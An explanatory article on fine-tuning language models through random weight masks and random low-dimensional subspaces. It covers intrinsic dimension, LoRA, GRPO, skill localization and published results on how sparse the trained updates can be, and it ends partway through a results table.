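# Fine-tuning with random parameter masks and random subspaces, and what it implies about where a skill is located

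## What does it mean to fine-tune through a random mask or a random subspace?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. Ordinarily, every adjustable number inside the network may change. In fine-tuning through a random mask or a random subspace, training can only search for the best combination of a small set of changes, chosen at random beforehand. With pretrained language models, the systems behind chatbots, this restricted version often performs nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning. This is useful to engineers who want cheaper training, but it complicates matters for researchers who want to know where in a network a learned skill is located.

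### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The language models in most experiments on this subject have between a hundred million and about ten billion weights, arranged mainly in rectangular tables (matrices). Training tries to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Each training step moves the weights a little against their slopes to lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the length of the step. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) picture the loss as a landscape of hills and valleys with one dimension per weight, and training as a path through it.

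A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a very large amount of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that responds to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them by gradient descent on a new task. The steps are usually much smaller than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, Lambert reports a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in fine-tuning.

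Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one of two kinds of fine-tuning that matter here, trains the model to reproduce example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but usually computes it only on the answer's tokens, not the question's.

Reinforcement learning supplies no model answer. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics or code the scorer can be a simple program that checks the result, an arrangement known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a learned scoring model in place of the checking program. For each question the model samples a group of answers with scores r₁, …, r_G, and answer i receives the advantage

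Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. Suppose the model produces eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model by removing the incentive to shift an answer's probability by more than a set fraction.

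Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most popular way to reduce them, called low-rank adaptation. The method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it, giving W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows have 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

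### Two random constructions

LoRA restricts the form of the change by design. A random mask leaves the restriction to chance. Write θ₀ for the list of all D pretrained weights. The fine-tuned weights are

θ = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ,

where Δ is a list of changes that starts at zero, m is a fixed list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where m has a one, training may change the weight. Where it has a zero, the weight keeps its pretrained value for good. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, toss a biased coin for each weight. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, draw a fixed share from each matrix separately, which spreads the trainable weights evenly through the network. In their implementation the computer works out the gradient for every weight and then multiplies it by m, so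 the frozen weights receive no update.

A mask's density is the share of weights it marks with a one, so a density of 1% means 99% sparsity. "Sparse" describes only the change to the weights. The frozen weights stay in the model and are still used, so it ends up with about as many non-zero weights as the original.

Densities from different experiments need to be compared with care, because the experiments mask different weights and may count them against different totals. Xu and Zhang train weights only in the query and value matrices of the attention layers, but count them against the whole model. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) attach a LoRA adapter, freeze A at random values, and train a chosen number of entries in B. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, they train 10,000 entries, which is 0.05% of an adapter of some 20 million parameters and less than 0.001%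 of the model's own weight count. Each of those entries also affects more of the matrix than a single weight does, because changing one entry of B shifts an entire row of W₀ + BA.

A random subspace drops the idea of picking weights. Li and colleagues write

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers, the only thing that training adjusts. Each column of P is a direction in the space of all weights, scaled to length one, and the matching entry of z records how far the model has moved along it. Since z starts at zero, training begins at θ₀. Li and colleagues mostly applied this to networks with random starting weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, put pretrained weights in the place of θ₀, and used the method to estimate a task's intrinsic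 dimension, the smallest d that reaches a set share of the full model's score.

A dense P can be too large to store. Aghajanyan and colleagues put its size at 1.42 terabytes for a model with some 350 million weights and d = 1,000, so they used a structured random transform that moves the weights in the same kind of way without writing out the matrix.

The mask is a special case of the subspace, in which each column of P has a single 1, in the row of a chosen weight, and 0s everywhere else. Such a column is a coordinate axis, so moving along it changes only that weight. With d distinct columns of this kind, Pz is zero outside the d chosen positions, so it is the masked update m ⊙ Δ. If P contains all D axes, the result is full fine-tuning.

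The two cases differ in how they use the full gradient g. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is Pᵀg. If the columns of P are dense random directions, each entry of Pᵀg is a weighted sum of the slopes along all D parameters. If they are coordinate axes, each entry is the slope along a single parameter.

### A model with six weights

Li and colleagues use a toy example with 1,000 weights and ten conditions, and a smaller version shows the difference. It has six weights, which start at θ₀ = (1, 0, 2, −1, 1, 2), and two conditions: the first three weights must add up to 4, and the last three to 3. The starting sums are 3 and 2, so each is short by 1. The loss is the sum of the squared shortfalls.

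Suppose we draw the mask m = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), which frees the second and fifth weights. Suppose also that the dense subspace is given by a matrix P with columns (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1)/√6 and (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1)/√6. Training adjusts two numbers in both cases. With the mask, it raises each free weight by 1. In the subspace, z converges to about (0.98, −0.49).

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
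|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| After training through the mask | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| After training in the dense subspace | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Both final models meet both conditions exactly. The mask got there by changing two weights and the dense subspace by changing all six.

A different random mask could have failed. If it had freed weights 1 and 2, the second sum could not have changed, and the loss would have stayed at 1. Of the 15 possible pairs of weights, the 9 that take one from each half solve the task, and the other 6 do not. With three free weights, 18 of the 20 possible masks work. A dense random subspace has almost no risk of failing this way. Li and colleagues note that when the solutions form a flat set, as they do here, a random subspace with at least as many dimensions as there are conditions will almost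 surely meet that set. They add that this guarantee no longer holds when the solutions form a more complicated shape, as they may in a real network.

The toy example also shows why masks need unusually high learning rates. At the start all six slopes equal −2. A step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises every free weight by 0.2, which raises each sum by 0.6 in full fine-tuning but by only 0.2 under the mask. The mask therefore needs three times the learning rate to make the same progress, and each of its free weights must change more in total. Xu and Zhang found this pattern in language models. At a density of 0.001%, their best learning rate was as high as 0.1, a value at which the other methods they tried quickly diverged. Anyone who tests a sparse random mask at a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the mask does not work.

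### From a set that suffices to a place where the skill sits

The alternative to a random draw is informed selection: give every weight a score and train the ones at the top. The score may be the size of the weight itself, or it may come from the gradient. Sehanobish and Lovering run N examples through the model before any training, note the slope g that each example gives for a parameter, and compute two scores:

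S = | average of g |  and  F = average of g².

S is large when the examples push the parameter in the same direction. F, an estimate of the parameter's Fisher information, is large when the loss is sensitive to the parameter, whichever direction each example pushes it. If two examples give slopes of +1 and −1, then S = 0 and F = 1.

Neither score would help in the toy task above, because all six slopes are the same. If the second condition instead involved only weight 4, just 3 of the 15 pairs could solve the task. The slopes of weights 5 and 6 would be zero, so a gradient score would discard them, and 3 of the 6 remaining pairs would work. How much selection helps therefore depends on how interchangeable the weights are for the task.

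The idea that some small part of a network is special has a well-known precedent in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018). Frankle and Carbin trained image classifiers from random starting weights, pruned the smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. They found that this subnetwork, often a fifth of the network or less, could be trained alone to the accuracy of the whole. Randomly chosen subnetworks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate, and these gaps widened as the subnetworks got sparser.

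Later work on pretrained models has produced many similar results, in which training one small set of weights, or copying it over, is enough to obtain a skill. We can call this sparse sufficiency. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights had effectively changed. In two test cases, they restarted from the original models and trained only those weights. The new models scored at least as well as the fully fine-tuned ones and had nearly identical weights.

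Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did no retraining. They made a graft, which copies the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of weights into the original model and leaves everything else as it was:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀.

An optimization procedure searched for the best mask γ. On a range of language classification tasks, grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy.

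Grafting a subset of fine-tuned weights into the original model is a harder test than training only that subset. In the toy model, full fine-tuning raises each of the six weights by a third. Copying over only the second and fifth therefore closes a third of each gap, while training only those two closes both gaps completely. Panigrahi and colleagues also found that, in a language model, grafting a small fraction of the weights worked far worse when the weights were chosen at random than when they were chosen by optimization.

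Panigrahi and colleagues write that γ "denotes the location of the skill", a natural inference if a few thousand weights are enough for a task. But being enough does not by itself show where the skill is if a random set of the same size, sharing almost no weights with the first, does equally well, because then nearly any set would be enough. Whether random sets do equally well is disputed, most sharply for reinforcement learning. Adewuyi and colleagues trained models through 20 different random masks at a density of 1%, and nearly all matched full fine-tuning. Sehanobish and Lovering found random placement adequate in SFT, but under GRPO it left base models roughly where they had started, while informed selection with the same number of trainable parameters recovered the accuracy of ordinary LoRA.

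## How many random directions does fine-tuning need?

Whether random parameters or directions are good enough for fine-tuning depends partly on how many are used. Since 2018, researchers have had a standard way to measure how many random directions are needed, which led to the claim that about 200 are enough to fine-tune a model with some 350 million weights. The claim is correct under its own definition of "enough", but that definition is weaker than it appears.

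### Raising d until training succeeds

Li and colleagues measure the intrinsic dimension of a task in five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way and record its score on examples held back from training.
2. Choose a small number of directions d and draw a random P.
3. Train z by gradient descent.
4. Score the resulting network on the same held-back examples.
5. Raise d and repeat until the score reaches 90% of the one from step 1. That value of d is d90.

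The six-weight model above needs two random directions, because fine-tuning has to meet two conditions. It would still need two if each condition involved a million weights. Intrinsic dimension is the number of conditions training has to meet, regardless of how many weights it can use to meet them.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. This again gives 2 for the flat solution set of the six-weight model, but for a set of limited extent it gives the full number of weights, because a random plane with fewer dimensions has some chance of missing the set. A usable measure therefore has to accept near-solutions, an occasional miss, or both. The accuracy threshold in step 5 allows this kind of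 tolerance, as Araya and colleagues point out.

Li and colleagues also considered a stricter threshold, a score statistically indistinguishable from that of full training. With this threshold, d varied widely. It could be nearly as large as the total number of weights when the full model was very well tuned, and it could drop sharply when training in a subspace happened to reduce overfitting and raise the score slightly. They chose 90% because small fluctuations in accuracy then had less effect on d.

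The measured value is an upper estimate, because a run can fail even if its subspace contains a good solution that gradient descent didn't find. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020) found in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases* that redrawing the random directions at every step gives significantly better accuracy than keeping them fixed throughout training. However, a run that redraws its directions can move through far more than d dimensions in total, so its success does not show that the intrinsic dimension is lower.

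### Small image networks trained from scratch

Li and colleagues made the first measurements on small networks that they trained from random weights, mostly to classify images. The table gives some of their results. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. LeNet and SqueezeNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

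| Task | Network | Weights (D) | d90 | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| Atari Pong, from pixels | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
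| MNIST with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 20% |

For a given task, d90 barely depended on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. An extra weight seems to add one more way of solving the task without making it harder. Li and colleagues repeated these runs three times at each d and found that which random P they drew affected the score much less than the number of directions did.

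As a control, Li and colleagues gave every MNIST training image a random label, so that the network could only memorize. They scored it on the training images, since nothing it learned could help with new ones. The same network that had needed about 750 directions for the real labels now needed 190,000, or 3.8 for each of the 50,000 images. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how well the network suits the task, and is not low for every task just because the network is large. A milder test of this match was to scramble the pixels of every image in the same fixed order. The fully connected network still needed 750 directions, because its architecture does not take into account which pixels are neighbours. LeNet's architecture does, and the number of directions it needed rose from 290 to 1,400.

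Even 500,000 directions were not enough on ImageNet. With that many, SqueezeNet reached 34.3% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for full training and the roughly 50% that the criterion required.

### Pretrained language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned mainly BERT and RoBERTa in this way, two models that learn in pretraining to fill in missing words. Their main tasks were MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing, and QQP, where it does the same for two questions posted online. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000. For each model and task, they ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000, trying four learning rates each time. Fine-tuning for such tasks adds a new output layer with random weights. They included this layer in the subspace too, so that training adjusted only d numbers.

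Aghajanyan and colleagues avoided storing P by using a transform called Fastfood, which Li and colleagues had already used for their largest networks. Fastfood randomly flips the signs of some entries of z, mixes the entries together, shuffles the results, multiplies each by its own random number, and mixes again. The mixing step replaces a pair of numbers (a, b) with (a + b, a − b) and repeats this with different pairings until every output is a signed sum of all the inputs. Repeating the whole process on z with new random numbers produces further blocks of output until there are D entries. The computer stores only the signs, shuffles and multipliers, so memory grows with D instead of with D times d. For a network of 60 million weights, with d at 1% of D, Li and colleagues timed one forward and backward pass at 0.8 seconds with Fastfood and estimated that it would take 4,399 seconds with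 a dense P.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also tried a variant that takes the network's layers into account. In layer i the weights become

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ (Pz)ᵢ,

where λᵢ is a trainable scale for that layer. In a model with m layers, m of the d trainable numbers are scales and the other d − m are coordinates in the random subspace. Training can then turn the random changes up in some layers and down in others. This makes the variant slightly less random than the plain method, since it learns where in the network the changes should be large.

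| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scales | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The figure of about 200 directions is for RoBERTa-large on MRPC, with layer scales. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret it as a description length, because given the pretrained model and the random seed used to generate P, less than a kilobyte of numbers encodes the task. From this they derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its m training examples. The bound grows with √(d/m) and does not depend on D. It covers only models trained inside the subspace, so it does not directly explain why ordinary fine-tuning works with few examples.

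To find out where the low numbers come from, they pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. d90 fell steadily, though pretraining isn't designed to lower it. The drop is more impressive because later versions of the model also scored higher under full fine-tuning, so fewer directions were enough to reach a higher threshold.

They found a similar decline with model size, but the evidence is weaker. Training the same kind of model at many sizes would have cost too much, so they compared existing models from eight families, which differ in training data and method as well as in size. They also used layer scales. Without them, BERT-large needs more directions than BERT-base on MRPC.

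*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) documents cases, across several model sizes and architectures, in which prolonged pretraining leaves a model less adaptable. Adaptability is a different measure from d90, since a model could need few directions and still fine-tune badly. Still, we can't assume that longer pretraining makes every kind of fine-tuning easier.

In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) used a different criterion. They measured the d at which half of the runs reach a target training loss. The success rate rises sharply around this value, which depends on the size and shape of the low-loss region as seen from the starting weights. A very small BERT learning to classify the sentiment of sentences needed 1,792 or 2,560 directions, depending on how the researchers generated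 them, or 0.43% or 0.62% of the 413,314 trainable weights. Two small image networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32% of their weights.

Pretraining does not seem to explain the whole difference, because a small vision transformer in the same experiments, also trained from scratch, needed only 0.02% to 0.18%. Its target was easy to reach, since the fully trained reference model was only 36% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14% on the harder CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat such thresholds as dependent on the whole experimental set-up and caution against extending their BERT result to large language models.

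### What does 90% of the full score demand?

The choice of target matters just as much for d90. Its target is 90% of the full score, and a model may get part of that score without learning anything. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the benchmark collection that includes MRPC and QQP, reports that 68% of MRPC's sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" is right about two thirds of the time.

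Let F be the full score and c the score from always guessing the commoner answer. Fine-tuning adds F − c, and the threshold 0.9F lies 0.9F − c above guessing. The share of the gain that a model must achieve is

(0.9F − c) / (F − c) = 1 − 0.1F / (F − c).

If c is zero, the share is 90%. As c approaches F, the share falls, and once c reaches 0.9F, guessing alone passes the test. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, report full scores on MRPC of 84.5% for BERT-base and 89.3% for RoBERTa-base. Together with their QQP score for BERT-base and the accuracies that Li and colleagues count as solving the image tasks, these give the following shares:

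| Task and model | Guessing (c) | Full score (F) | 90% threshold | Share of the gain required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10% | 99% | 89.1% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 10% | 58% | 52.2% | 88% |
| QQP, BERT-base | 63% | 91.1% | 82.0% | 68% |
| MRPC, RoBERTa-base | 68.4% | 89.3% | 80.4% | 57% |
| MRPC, BERT-base | 68.4% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 47% |

The criterion was reasonable for ten-way image classification but is much more lenient for two-way language tasks. RoBERTa-large scores about 90% on MRPC with full fine-tuning, and the 200 or so directions needed to produce only a little under 60% of the gain from fine-tuning to meet the criterion.

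The threshold is also imprecise on MRPC. The development set has 408 examples, of which 68.4% belong to the more common class, according to a table in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023). Always guessing that class gets 279 right, and BERT-base passes the threshold with 311. The difference is 32 examples, and sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 9 examples.

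Passing the 90% test on QQP does not show that a model has learned everything full fine-tuning would have taught its encoder, the stack of layers between the word embeddings and the output layer. When Zhang and colleagues froze BERT-base's encoder and trained only the embeddings and output layer, the model still scored 84.5% on QQP, above the 82.0% threshold. However, those two parts contain millions of weights, far more than the d numbers trained in a subspace run.

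The number of directions needed also depends on which model sets the target score. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, needed 1,000 to 2,000 directions to reach the threshold set by LeNet, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher score.

None of this invalidates comparisons within one task that use one criterion. For example, the fall of d90 during pretraining is not caused by the lenient threshold. But the results do not show that a few hundred random directions can replace full fine-tuning.

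Matching full fine-tuning's score appears to take more directions, though still very few relative to the model's size. *Uni-LoRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) randomly divides the entries of a LoRA adapter into d groups and moves the entries in each group together, which confines the adapter to a random subspace. With 23,040 trained numbers, RoBERTa-base averaged 85.3 on six GLUE tasks, against 85.2 for full fine-tuning and 86.6 for ordinary LoRA. RoBERTa-large scored 91.3% on MRPC, slightly above LoRA's 90.2%.

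The same method also worked on larger models trained on worked mathematics problems. With about 520,000 trained numbers, Mistral-7B scored 68.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 67.0% for full fine-tuning. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 18.2%, compared with 18.6% for full fine-tuning. *Uni-LoRA* used 23,040 trained numbers to match an earlier method, so that figure is not a minimum, but it is about a hundred times the well-known 200. These results are for supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does for the same performance.

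### Directions taken from a training run

Zhang and colleagues asked whether well-chosen directions could do better than random ones. They first fine-tuned a model in full and saved a copy of its weights after each of 32 passes through the data (64 for the largest dataset). For each layer of the encoder, they stacked the copies into a table with one row per copy and about seven million columns. They used singular value decomposition to extract the directions that account for the variation among the rows. This gave 32 directions per layer, or 384 for the 12 layers of BERT-base. They then returned to the pretrained weights and trained again, letting each layer move only along its 32 directions.

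The embeddings and output layer remained fully trainable, so the model had more than 384 trainable parameters. Zhang and colleagues also averaged 16 separately initialized copies of z, because single copies gave unstable results. This raises the number of trained values but not the number of directions. The table shows average scores over eight GLUE tasks.

| Encoder | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
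| Frozen | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| Trained along random directions | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| Trained along extracted directions | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Fully trained | 82.1 | 85.4 |

The extracted directions recovered 93% of the gain from training the encoder for BERT and 96% for RoBERTa. The same number of random directions recovered 22% for BERT and 50% for RoBERTa. On MRPC, RoBERTa's score with random directions was exactly the guessing rate.

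Random directions clearly performed worse, but this was to be expected with so few of them. Zhang and colleagues allowed 384, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues had needed 1,861 to bring BERT-base to the 90% threshold on MRPC. The experiment shows that chosen directions are far more efficient, but not how many random ones would be needed to match them.

Once full fine-tuning has succeeded, there is always a very small subspace that contains a solution, because the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones is itself a one-dimensional subspace. Intrinsic dimension is informative because it counts random directions, which the experimenter draws without knowing the solution.

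A test of transfer avoids part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues took one saved model from each of the eight tasks and used them to build a subspace with eight directions per layer. BERT fine-tuned in this subspace averaged 82.5, slightly above full fine-tuning. They then left out the model for the task under test, so the seven remaining directions came only from other tasks. The average fell to 76.5, still well above the 70.8 for eight random directions. So different tasks partly share the directions of useful changes. Some of the benefit may also come from knowledge of the other tasks, since moving toward a model trained on another task brings in what that model learned. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT did better in the subspace from the other tasks (75.2%) than with full fine-tuning on RTE itself (66.9%). One of those other tasks, MNLI,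 is a much larger dataset of the same kind.

Training along the extracted directions also changed a small number of individual weights much more than the rest, which did not happen with random directions. Zhang and colleagues call these weights outlier dimensions. They set to zero every weight whose change was at least three standard deviations from the mean, about a quarter of a million weights or 0.3% of the encoder, and then fine-tuned the model in full. BERT fell to 68.4% on MRPC and 50.9% on the two-way sentiment task SST-2, which is no better than guessing. When they zeroed the same number of random weights instead, it scored 84.5% and 91.8%, almost the same as the intact model.

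The experiment supports a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the outliers are crucial for bringing out task-specific knowledge. Setting a weight to zero removes its pretrained value along with any change from fine-tuning, so it can damage abilities that every task relies on. Of the 120 outliers that Zhang and colleagues list (the ten largest in each of BERT's 12 layers), 40 belong to layer normalization, a step that rescales a layer's internal signals. Each scaling weight in this step controls one signal at every position in the text. Normalization accounts for only about 0.04% of an encoder layer's weights, so random draws would almost always miss these outliers. Resetting the outliers to their pretrained values instead of zero would have better tested whether the changes specific to the task were located there.

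More recent work applies the trajectory idea to reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the gain in reasoning to a single leading component of each weight matrix's update. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) decomposes a series of models saved during GRPO training, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and reconstructs the later weights from a few directions. Both papers derive their directions from a training run, so they don't test random ones.

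### Comparing styles of reasoning

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put the measure to a new use, comparing ways of writing example solutions while keeping the model and the problems fixed. Their 14 styles for GSM8K included bare answers, short explanations, long explanations with checking, and Python programs that an interpreter runs. For each style, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, using adapters of 20 or 30 sizes, and recorded the smallest adapter that reached a given accuracy on the training problems.

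They also changed the threshold to one absolute accuracy for all styles, 63.0% for the larger model and 24.3% for the smaller, because a percentage of each style's own best score would have set a low bar for the weak styles. This avoids much of the trouble with MRPC. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 80% or 70% of the reference accuracy hardly changed how well the ranking of styles predicted performance.

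Styles that needed smaller adapters generally produced better models. In the 4-billion-weight model, the rank correlation between adapter size and average accuracy on six test sets was 0.93, where 1 means that a smaller adapter always went with higher accuracy. In the smaller model it was 0.75. Programs needed 1.5 million trained parameters and led to an average accuracy of 46%, while bare answers needed 5.2 billion and led to 7%. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the short explanations with ones that reached a wrong answer, the number of trained parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion. This resembles the effect of random labels on MNIST, where examples without a consistent pattern also took far more degrees of freedom to fit.

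However, Prasad and colleagues used LoRA adapters instead of random projections, which are hard to optimize in larger models. They varied the adapters' rank and which parts of the model they were attached to. LoRA trains both of its matrices, so it learns which directions to move in, whereas the random projection P fixes them in advance. LoRA's parameter count also differs from the number of independent directions. At full rank, the two factors of a square matrix hold twice as many numbers as the matrix itself, which is how the parameter count for bare answers could exceed the model's own. The results rank styles of explanation by how large an adapter they require, but do not show whether the same number of random directions would have been enough.

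## How well does training a few random weights work in supervised fine-tuning?

In most experiments with random masks, the target is the score of full fine-tuning, whereas intrinsic-dimension experiments usually stop at 90% of it. In supervised fine-tuning, models often reach the full score when fewer than one weight in a thousand is trained, provided the learning rate is high enough. The sparsest masks score lower, especially when a large training set gives the model more to learn.

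### How sparse can the mask be?

Xu and Zhang tested random masks on three sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, using eleven tasks. In two of the tasks, SQuAD and DROP, the model writes a short answer to a question about a passage. In the other nine, the sentiment task SST-2 and eight tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, it chooses between given answers. They trained each model on 1,000 examples per task for five epochs (passes through the data) and averaged the scores over three runs.

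Xu and Zhang applied LoRA to the same query and value matrices as the masks. For every method, density and task, they tried six learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, each ten times the last, and kept the best. The table gives the average over the eleven tasks.

| Method | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
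| Random mask, 10% | 63.29 | 71.67 | 76.57 |
| Random mask, 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random mask, 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random mask, 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

Training a random 0.1% of the weights matches full fine-tuning in all three models. At 0.001%, the largest model loses less than a point, while the smallest loses more than five. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks.

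This is true of density, but 0.001% means about 1,250 weights in the smallest model and 130,000 in the largest. Most of the advantage disappears if we compare equal numbers of weights. With about 130,000 trained weights, the three models, from smallest to largest, scored 0.3 points below, 0.2 above and 0.7 below their own full fine-tuning. With about 13,000, the smallest model fell 1.8 points short and the middle one 3.5. The tasks seem to need a certain number of trainable weights, and a larger model does not need fewer. Li and colleagues earlier found much the same for random directions in small image networks.

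The averages also hide differences between tasks, because training could barely improve the scores on some of them. With 0.001% of OPT-125M's weights trainable, the best learning rate on ReCoRD, a reading task, was 0.000001. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and there were at most 625 steps, so the 1,250 trainable weights hardly moved. The model still scored 51.2, compared with 50.8 for full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, which is more informative, training 0.001% of the weights instead of all of them lowered the score from 62.4 to 41.9 for the smallest model, from 81.2 to 77.6 for the middle one, and from 87.3 to 86.0 for the largest.

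Another task, CB, adds noise. OPT-13B scored 89.3 on it at a density of 10%, 76.2 at 5% and 85.1 at 1%, a swing large enough to shift the eleven-task average by more than a point. Without CB, the average for OPT-13B is 75.3 with full fine-tuning and 75.0, 74.8 and 74.1 at the three lower densities in the table. The 0.01% mask no longer beats full fine-tuning, and the average falls slightly with each drop in density.

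Xu and Zhang found a similar pattern with images. They fine-tuned the vision part of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, on five classification tasks, masking the feed-forward layers instead of attention. At 1% density, every score was within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning. At 0.01%, accuracy was between 93.3% and 99.3%, but the error rate at least doubled on four of the five tasks. On traffic signs, for example, it rose from 0.8% to 3.2%.

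### Sparser masks need larger learning rates

Earlier research had typically treated random masking as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang attribute their better results to the choice of learning rate, since the best rate depends strongly on density. Their experiments on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights show this most clearly. Each cell gives the score and, in brackets, the learning rate that produced it. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in COPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

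| Method | SST-2 | WiC | RTE | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 94.7 (0.000001) | 71.9 (0.000001) | 85.9 (0.00001) | 87.0 (0.000001) |
| LoRA | 95.4 (0.0001) | 72.7 (0.0001) | 86.5 (0.001) | 85.0 (0.0001) |
| Mask, 1% | 95.4 (0.0001) | 72.1 (0.00002) | 85.4 (0.0001) | 87.0 (0.0002) |
| Mask, 0.1% | 95.5 (0.001) | 70.6 (0.0005) | 85.4 (0.001) | 87.0 (0.002) |
| Mask, 0.01% | 95.5 (0.01) | 70.5 (0.01) | 85.6 (0.01) | 88.0 (0.005) |
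| Mask, 0.001% | 95.5 (0.05) | 71.7 (0.05) | 83.0 (0.05) | 88.0 (0.05) |

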